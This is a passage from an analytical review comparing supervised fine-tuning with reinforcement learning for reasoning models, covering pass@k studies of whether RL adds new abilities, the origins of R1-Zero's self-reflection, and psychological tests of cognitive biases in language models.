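| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards given as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of directions, street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
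| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The two rows on directions give accuracy per step of the route.)

When the rules changed, SFT lowered performance by more than reinforcement learning raised it. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT suggests that the model had almost stopped using the part of the prompt that states the rule. Flawless demonstrations could have the same effect, because examples that always use compass directions never show when to use anything else. The experiment compares training methods and includes no models that differ only in who wrote their examples, so it can't show whether human authorship caused the fall.

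Reinforcement learning also used only one rule in training but didn't have this effect. Training on the model's own attempts probably changes the model less, since it mostly adjusts how often the model does things it already does. The equal compute budgets may also have contributed, because reinforcement learning uses part of its budget to generate attempts. That leaves less for updating the model, so the model has less chance to overfit.

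The models trained by reinforcement learning could also retry a problem after a verifier identified the error in their answer. In the text version of the card game, accuracy under the new rule rose by 0.48 percentage points when the model got a single check per problem, and by 5.99 points when it got ten checks with the same total computation. Reinforcement learning with a single check therefore explains little of the improvement in this game, although it did not reduce accuracy under the new rule as more SFT did.

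The amount of SFT before reinforcement learning also mattered. Every attempt to train the model on the card game without SFT failed, because the base model's responses rambled and the verifier could find no answer to reward. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule when the rules changed, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance. This is some of the most direct support for DeepSeek's suspicion that SFT can restrict what a model learns later. But the harm came from too much training on narrow examples, and a developer could avoid it by stopping SFT sooner or varying the rules.

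*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* is a standard citation for the superiority of reinforcement learning, but later work has questioned how general its result is. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap to the training data and proposes narrowing it by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that distillation can match or beat reinforcement learning in fairly small models, as it did in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter test. If better examples can close much of the gap, then memorisation is common when SFT uses narrow data but is not an unavoidable result of the SFT loss.

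### Finding the best explanation

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. They trained two small models on a pool of 2,400 problems, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event or working out a missing fact. For the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version, they generated synthetic reasoning traces for the same problems, in the format required of the reinforcement learning version.

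They then tested the models on 11 unfamiliar tasks, including medical diagnosis, murder mysteries and debugging. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on synthetic traces | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| The same, but on general reasoning problems | −0.80 | −1.73 |
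| Reinforcement learning, also rewarding the reasoning | +8.15 | +7.31 |

In this experiment, imitation failed even though humans wrote none of the traces, so the problem was either imitation in general or these particular traces. The DeepSeek model had already learned from R1's reasoning, and copying different traces could easily have disrupted what it knew.

The averages overstate how broadly reinforcement learning helped. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the murder mysteries rose from 26.4% to 56.4% when training rewarded only correct answers. Without that task, its average gain falls from 3.77 points to about 1.1, and Qwen3-4B's falls from 5.91 to about 4.4. The choice of problems mattered as much as the choice of method, since reinforcement learning on general reasoning problems left both models slightly worse than before.

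The bottom row is relevant to DeepSeek's hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns limit exploration. For the models in that row, Salimi and colleagues added rewards for two features that people associate with good abductive reasoning. The trace had to account for the details of the evidence, and it had to work from the evidence towards an explanation instead of assuming one and arguing backwards. Another language model judged both features.

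These human-designed standards raised accuracy and also seem to have encouraged exploration. The DeepSeek model scored 1.22 before training on a measure of how many different explanations it considered, 1.16 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 1.53 after training with the extra rewards. A language model also produced these scores, and the researchers warn that using similar judgements for training and evaluation may be circular. The accuracy gains don't depend on that judge, though, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that human patterns generally limit models.

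### Demonstrations with no wasted steps

Researchers rarely know the best possible reasoning trace for a problem. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using artificial tasks whose shortest solutions a program can generate. Their small image-generating models receive a picture of a problem, draw a series of new pictures that each add one reasoning step, and then draw the answer.

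In one picture task, the model must find a shortest path through a maze and add up the numbers along the way. In another, it must solve a sum, count the dots in several regions and paint the region whose count matches the result. The researchers first trained the model on flawed demonstrations of these tasks. The maze demonstrations took a longer path than necessary, and half of the painting demonstrations marked the wrong region before marking the right one. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on more flawed demonstrations, on optimal ones, or on the copies' own attempts.

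The initial demonstrations for two text-based tasks, arithmetic expressions and word problems, were of the kind the researchers called optimal. On all six tasks, the larger models, with 130 million parameters, did better after practising on their own attempts than after training on optimal demonstrations. On word problems they scored 84.6% after practice and 39.0% after training on optimal demonstrations, and on the painting task with sums they scored 73.2% and 61.0%. Models with 33 million parameters did better with their own attempts on four of the six tasks.

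This result does not cleanly show that even perfect examples hold a model back, because the "optimal" demonstrations on the text tasks were the shortest solutions but not the easiest for the model to carry out. They contained few pictures because they often combined several calculations into one, whereas models that learned through reinforcement learning used smaller steps. On arithmetic expressions, the smaller model's average solution grew from 3.34 to 4.53 pictures with reinforcement learning, while the models trained on demonstrations stayed between 3.3 and 3.4.

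As in Patel's study, a computer program wrote the steps that didn't suit the model, so human bias can't be the cause. Writing smaller steps may fix the problem. In another experiment in the same paper, a model with 130 million parameters reached 78.6% on word problems through supervised training alone. The standard demonstrations for expressions in that experiment showed one calculation per picture. If the demonstrations for word problems used the same format, most of the gap between 39.0% and 84.6% came from badly sized steps rather than imitation.

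The picture tasks involve a different kind of comparison, although the researchers call both kinds reinforcement learning. For these tasks, they used a method like STaR. They kept the model's correct solutions with the fewest pictures, cleaned up the drawings, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The model was still learning by imitation, but from its own best solutions, and its failed attempts had no effect on training.

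The picture tasks are therefore useful for testing whether a model learns better from its own attempts than from someone else's, apart from any benefit of learning from failure. The results suggest that it does, but some of the advantage may come from extra training. In each round, the model could make up to four updates on its own solutions, while the model trained on demonstrations made one.

The models also learned to avoid the detours in their original demonstrations. Selection can therefore remove a bad habit learned through imitation, provided that some of the model's attempts avoid it and the selection rule favours those attempts. Both conditions held here, since half of the original demonstrations in three of the four picture tasks had no detour, and the researchers explicitly selected short solutions.

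### Reference solutions as hints

Wu and colleagues' hints let a model use someone else's solution without imitating its text, and the same idea works within reinforcement learning. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, they show the model the start of a reference solution the next time it comes up, and they reveal more after each further round of failures. Once the model succeeds, they start hiding the solution again.

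When an attempt with a hint earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt, the model trains on it as if it had answered the original question without help. The reference solution affects which ideas the model tries, but the model writes every trace it learns from, and the verifier selects which traces to keep.

Hints make a first success far more likely. Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and a hinted attempt with probability 0.2. Eight unaided attempts have about a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success, while four unaided and four hinted attempts together have a 59% chance.

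Phan and colleagues tested what happens when the reference solutions contain systematic errors, the situation described in DeepSeek's argument about bias. In their simulation, a hard problem requires four difficult decisions. These decisions come in eight types, and the reference solutions are always wrong about three of those types.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solved none of the hard problems after three passes through the data, because its attempts almost never succeeded. A model that also imitated the reference solutions levelled off at 12.8%, roughly the share of problems that contain none of the three faulty types. If the four types in each problem are chosen at random, that share is about 15% with repeats allowed and 7% without. The model had learned the errors in the reference solutions and could not improve further, much as DeepSeek's argument predicts.

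With hints and the verifier's check, accuracy on the hard problems reached 99.5%. The model accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted attempts per run, but the same types of decision came up in many problems, so a few successes were enough to start ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the check and let the model learn from every hinted attempt, it did about as badly as the imitator. Showing the whole solution every time was worse, because the model learned to copy the final answer, and its accuracy fell to the 1% expected from guessing once the solution was removed.

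The method also helped a real language model, though by much less. On four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.1% before training, 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.8% with hints. Flawed reference solutions can therefore still be useful when a verifier filters what the model learns from them. But the verifier in these experiments checks only answers, so it would miss a bad reasoning habit that usually still leads to the right answer.

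## Tests of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems its base model could already solve occasionally, then a model like R1-Zero is still limited to what its base model can do. Because the base model learned to reason largely from human-written text, this would greatly weaken DeepSeek's claim that a model trained without human traces is free to find better strategies. Researchers have tried to settle this by checking whether trained models solve problems that their base models can't.

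### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual test is pass@k with a large k, because pass@1 can rise without a model learning anything new. Suppose a base model solves each of four problems on half of its attempts and each of six others on 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves each of seven of these problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other three.

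| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.2% | 56.6% | 83.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 63.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The trained model is three times as accurate as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more problems once each gets 35 attempts. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

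To reduce the effect of luck, researchers usually sample n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models that catch up

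Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, sampling up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Most of the models for the other two kinds of problem started from instruction-tuned models.

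The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On one of these tests, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

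Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its scores on new competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points on these problems but by 16.4 points on the training problems, so the model was probably overfitting while the range of problems it could solve shrank. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to where it began. These results are better evidence that reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's range than that reinforcement learning necessarily reduces it.

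A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, and luck matters more as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correctly reasoned solution. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Their reading may have been generous, though. One solution they print as correct concerns a town of 900 residents, where 195 own diamond rings, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own garden spades and everyone owns candy hearts. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three, and the question is how many own all four. The base model twice reached an impossible result, noticed, and started again. It then added the numbers of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracted 805 instead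 of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, giving the right answer, 73.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its traces beat its base model at every value of k, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. In this comparison only imitation extended the model's range, the reverse of what DeepSeek's argument would suggest. But R1's traces may contain strategies that emerged during its own reinforcement learning, or only strategies that its much larger base model already had.

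Yue and colleagues think that pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible but also limits it, because text that departs far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Training therefore pushes the model back towards familiar approaches. However, their evidence comes from fairly short training. Their own longest run had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, which they did not test.

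### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project involving researchers at NVIDIA, responded directly to such doubts. Its developers argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range if it runs for long enough, especially on tasks that the base model handles badly. To keep the model exploring, they penalized it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and regularly replaced that copy with a newer one, among other methods. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from R1's traces by distillation, so it did not start from human text alone.

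In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, since a rare success may turn up in one set of samples and not in another, but it wouldn't make losses nearly four times as common as gains.

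The first version of the model gave very different results on different puzzles.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Colouring a graph with 20 nodes | 0% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 100% | 4,096 |
| Moving boxes on a grid | 2.4% | 9.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 16,384 |
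| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% | 1,024 |

The starting model solved only 4.4% of the graph-colouring problems within 16 attempts but nine in ten within 4,096, so stopping at 16 would have made graph colouring look like a new ability. The box puzzle is better evidence that reinforcement learning added an ability, because ProRL kept its lead over the starting model to the end of the test. Still, no finite number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. If it fails 8,192 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success is below about 0.037% per attempt.

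Wu and colleagues also show mathematically that making existing solutions more likely doesn't have to cost a model anything. Let c be the probability that it answers a question correctly, and suppose training multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor w. The new probability of a correct answer is

$$\frac{wc}{1-c+wc}.$$

If a base model solves a question in 0.1% of attempts, and training makes correct solutions 1,000 times as likely relative to incorrect ones, its success rate rises to about 50%. In this idealized case, every correct solution becomes more likely, so pass@k can't fall for any k. In practice, a model learns from a few attempts at a time, which may all use the same approach, and what it learns on one question changes its answers to others. This probably accounts for many of the losses in pass@k. Even if training only reweights a base model's solutions,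 it could be very valuable, because a method that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with reinforcement learning. On the Minerva test, the reinforcement learning copy solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT copy. With 256 attempts, the SFT copy solved 66.9% and the reinforcement learning copy 55.2%. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. In this experiment, reinforcement learning restricted the model's range more than imitation did, although DeepSeek had worried that imitation would restrict exploration.

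### Combining steps the model already knows

New abilities are hard to recognise on ordinary mathematics tests because nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that change strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function does, then hid the definitions behind names such as func_16. They then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the model to apply several functions in sequence. For example, if one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying both to "cat" gives "tactac".

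Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to combine string functions when training covered only single functions. When training included problems with two functions, the model also learned to solve problems with more than two without practising them. It then did better on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without practising combinations there, if it already knew the basic operations. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same string problems produced neither result. Unlike this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also used failed attempts and kept generating new attempts as the model changed.

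The pass@k results depended on problem difficulty. According to a blog summary of the study, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the starting model caught up on problems with one function and, to a lesser extent, two, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with three or more functions, the trained model stayed well ahead regardless of the number of attempts. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results come from tasks on which base models already had a decent chance of success.

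Other experiments have found similar gains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and drew each solution as a tree showing which operations feed into which. The models learned to solve larger puzzles than those they were trained on and to produce trees with unfamiliar shapes. They mastered balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and continued to struggle with solutions nested entirely on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

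*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, makes a stronger case because its researchers controlled everything the model saw in pretraining. The model learned individual rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then was trained with a reward for correct final answers. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts helped only at first.

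*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to larger models by joining pairs of existing problems, so that the answer to the first supplied a number for the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already have solved the same chains with more tries.

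Some attempts to teach composition have failed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each of two mathematical skills and found that they usually couldn't combine them, even when they had mastered both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. *OMEGA* also included problems that required a different kind of solution from those in training, which is closer to a test of new strategies than the composition experiments are. Accuracy on most of these problems stayed near zero after reinforcement learning.

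*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees more directly with Yuan and colleagues. It used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large improvements after SFT that included chains of two, but none after SFT on the separate skills alone.

A possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model practised on easier combinations. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of correctly passing a result from one part of a problem to the next, and makes no other mistakes. It then solves one in ten two-part problems but only one in 10,000 five-part problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, it succeeds at least once on about 81% of two-part problems and 0.16% of five-part problems. A model trained only on five-part problems would therefore have almost no successes to learn from.

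*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. When supervised training on combinations came first, it raised accuracy to about 40% and gave reinforcement learning successes to build on. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 50%, with half the total training tokens. With a simpler set of functions, the two stages reached 48% and 61%.

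### The edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when reinforcement learning helps by controlling all of a model's training. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths and measured pass@128. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky answers.

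On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the base model. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, worked best. That practice also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly solve at all.

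The researchers use this to reconcile the opposing findings. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues used functions that don't appear in pretraining text. Reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are hard but the model can occasionally solve them. A model with 100 million parameters trained on artificial problems is very different from R1-Zero, but the explanation also fits most of the larger experiments.

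Pretraining also determined whether reasoning carried over to new settings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue wrote problems with the same arithmetic about different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When examples from a setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to reason about that setting. With 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had needed only two.

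The same researchers tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to learn by predicting text, but from examples closer to the problems it will practise during reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

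Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a comparable result with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or not at all. For each model, they chose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

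Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Some of that gain may have come from the choice of practice problems rather than the teacher's solutions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that showing a model how to reason necessarily restricts it. The teacher's instructions even called for particular habits, including self-reflection and exploring several approaches.

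### Where R1-Zero's reflection came from

R1-Zero's tendency to stop, express doubt and try again is DeepSeek's best-known evidence that a model can develop reasoning habits by itself. Guo and colleagues asked three experts to suggest words that signal reflection, then merged the suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

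The fivefold increase in words such as "wait" and "however" shows that reinforcement learning changed the model's behaviour, but not that it created the habit of reflection, because the count started above zero. "But" and "however" are also ordinary words that often don't signal that the model is checking its work. DeepSeek reports total counts without adjusting for length, so longer answers would raise them even if the model reflected no more often per page. The late surge in "wait" came at roughly the same time as DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers.

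Base models reflect without reinforcement learning. The Qwen model that answered the question about candy hearts wrote that "there is an error in our calculations" and later proposed a different approach. Liu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in base models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), and Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tied models' improvement under reinforcement learning to habits the models already had. Yue and colleagues cite three more studies that trace reflection to the base model.

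DeepSeek's account of its base model makes it likely that V3-Base learned self-correction from human writing. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it saw "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but these are unlikely to have included a reasoning model's long traces, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. Forum threads and worked solutions in which people correct themselves are a more plausible source.

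Even R1-Zero's mixing of languages, which looks inhuman, may have come from its pretraining text. DeepSeek suggests that the model mixed languages because that text was mostly in Chinese and English.

### Human reasoning without human-written traces

The supplement to DeepSeek's paper describes R1-Zero as exploring reasoning patterns "independent of human priors". This is true only of the stage after pretraining. If exposure to human reasoning limited a model's performance, R1-Zero would be limited too, and its high scores aren't evidence of how a model would perform without human examples.

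DeepSeek's concern is still reasonable in a narrower form, since too much SFT on uniform examples did lasting damage to the model in Chu and colleagues' card game. But reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's range, and Cai and colleagues widened that range with a few well-chosen examples. The variety and difficulty of the examples seem to matter more than whether a model is trained on any.

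The composition experiments don't rule out new strategies. A model can learn every step from human text and still combine them in a way that no person has tried, as AlphaZero did with a provoked pawn move and a queen sacrifice. So far, the controlled experiments have shown models building longer or differently shaped chains of known operations, which is a real gain in ability but much less than finding a better method that people had missed.

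## Psychological tests for human biases in models

DeepSeek didn't test R1 or R1-Zero for the cognitive biases that it blames on human-written traces. Psychologists have standard tests for dozens of biases, and other researchers have given many of these tests to language models. The results can show whether fine-tuning adds biases to a base model, and whether models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning have fewer biases.

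### Three meanings of human bias

"Human bias" can mean three different problems in this debate. One is the psychologist's meaning, a systematic error of judgement. Examples include anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, and framing, where the wording of a choice changes the decision. For instance, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Another example is belief bias, where people accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true, whether or not it follows from the premises.

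Annotators also have habits of style and method. NVIDIA's volunteers tended to state a conclusion before justifying it. Someone who always uses algebra may never think of drawing a diagram. A model that copied such habits might try fewer approaches, even though the habits aren't errors.

Bias can also come from selection. People publish the solutions that worked, so a collection of published proofs understates how often approaches fail, even if every author reasoned perfectly. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) mentions a related effect called reporting bias, in which people write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. It cites evidence that pretrained models favour infrequent actions over common ones.

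Keeping failed attempts in the data would correct for selecting only successful ones, and recruiting people with different training would make the methods more varied. Neither would help if all the contributors misjudged probabilities in the same way, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Psychological tests measure these errors of judgement, which are what people normally mean by "cognitive biases", the term DeepSeek uses.

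### Diamonds, gems and nonsense words

*Instructed to Bias* tests for belief bias with items such as this one: all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The argument is invalid because the transparent gems might all be sapphires. But its conclusion is true in the real world, so a biased reader calls the argument valid. A control version uses nonsense words: all zint are thade, and some thade are snaff, so some zint are snaff.

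The bias score compares real and nonsense versions:

$$\text{score}=\text{share correct when belief and logic agree}-\text{share correct with nonsense words}.$$

Suppose a model rejects 90% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as the one about pearls, but only 40% of invalid arguments in nonsense words. Its score is 0.50, because it rejected many of the arguments for their unbelievable conclusions rather than their faulty logic. A model whose answers depend only on logic scores 0.

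The researchers also tested the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over risky ones that are worth more on average. For example, many people choose a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. The table compares three base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
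|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The base models show almost no bias and the fine-tuned ones show a lot, which seems to support DeepSeek's claim, but a base model can also score zero because it can't do the task. A model that calls every argument valid will show no difference between arguments about gems and arguments about thade. In another of the tests, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. Among the GPT models, bias on the syllogisms rose along with accuracy, as it would if fine-tuning made the models competent enough for an existing bias to show. The fine-tuning data also consisted of instructions and responses in general, with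 no comparison between human-written and model-written reasoning.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Two years later, three of the same researchers tested where the biases came from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets their developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar biases if the datasets caused them, while models built on the same base should have had similar biases if pretraining did.

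The researchers scored every model on 32 biases and used the silhouette score to measure how well the models formed groups. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other group. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 also had opposite belief biases for valid arguments, with scores of −0.32 and 0.50. After the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

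So the base model predicted a model's biases better than the fine-tuning data did, although even 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the researchers can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, to save computing power, and this may have limited how much the fine-tuning data could change the models.

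This result weakens the claim that human traces introduce cognitive biases. It is more plausible that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already had, which would also explain the 2023 findings. If most of the bias comes from pretraining, R1-Zero would still have most of it despite skipping the human-written traces. However, the experiment used instruction data, which mostly shows a model what to answer. It didn't include long traces in which people misjudge evidence step by step, and training on thousands of those could have a larger effect.

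### Reasoning models on standard tests

Early studies of whether written reasoning reduces bias gave mixed results. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used questions designed to prompt a quick wrong answer, and found that a chain of thought helped models avoid that answer. ChatGPT models solved most of the questions even without one. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues chose tasks on which deliberate thinking makes people do worse. They found that a chain of thought also made models worse at learning statistical patterns from examples, recognising images and classifying items when the pattern has exceptions. These failures resemble human ones, but the researchers point out that the structure of a task can cause errors in both people and models, so the models may not have inherited the failures from people.

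Later studies tested models trained to reason at length. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on scenarios covering eight biases and collected 2.8 million responses. The table shows the share of responses that avoided the biased answer. Representativeness bias means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

| Model | All eight biases | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness |
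|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.4% | 60.2% | 72.3% | 40.1% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 80.0% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 78.0% | 86.5% | 72.8% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 50.6% |
| Llama-70B distilled from R1 | 73.8% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 41.7% |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with framing more than with other biases. This understates the Qwen results, where QwQ did better than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases. But distillation from R1 gave Llama no overall advantage, even though it raised Qwen's score by nearly nine points. The effect of R1's traces therefore seems to depend on the model trained on them, which fits the finding about pretraining.

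In some of the scenarios, sensible answers also count as biased. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one wearing overalls and the other dress clothes, and the unbiased answer is that either could be the therapist. Clothes are evidence of a person's job, so it seems reasonable to guess that the therapist is the one in dress clothes. A higher score on such items may only mean that a model has learned to be cautious about stereotypes.

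*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, pairing reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning versions or relatives. The models are given 30 management decisions, each with a neutral version and one with an irrelevant change, such as an added number or a different frame. The score is the shift in the average answer divided by the length of the scale, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction typical of people.

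The reasoning models were no less biased. Their answers shifted by 0.031 more on average than their counterparts' did, regardless of direction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157). DeepSeek's pair fits this pattern, with an average shift of 0.275 for R1 and 0.249 for its chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Kraishan didn't test R1-Zero, so we can't tell from these figures whether R1's cold start made any difference.

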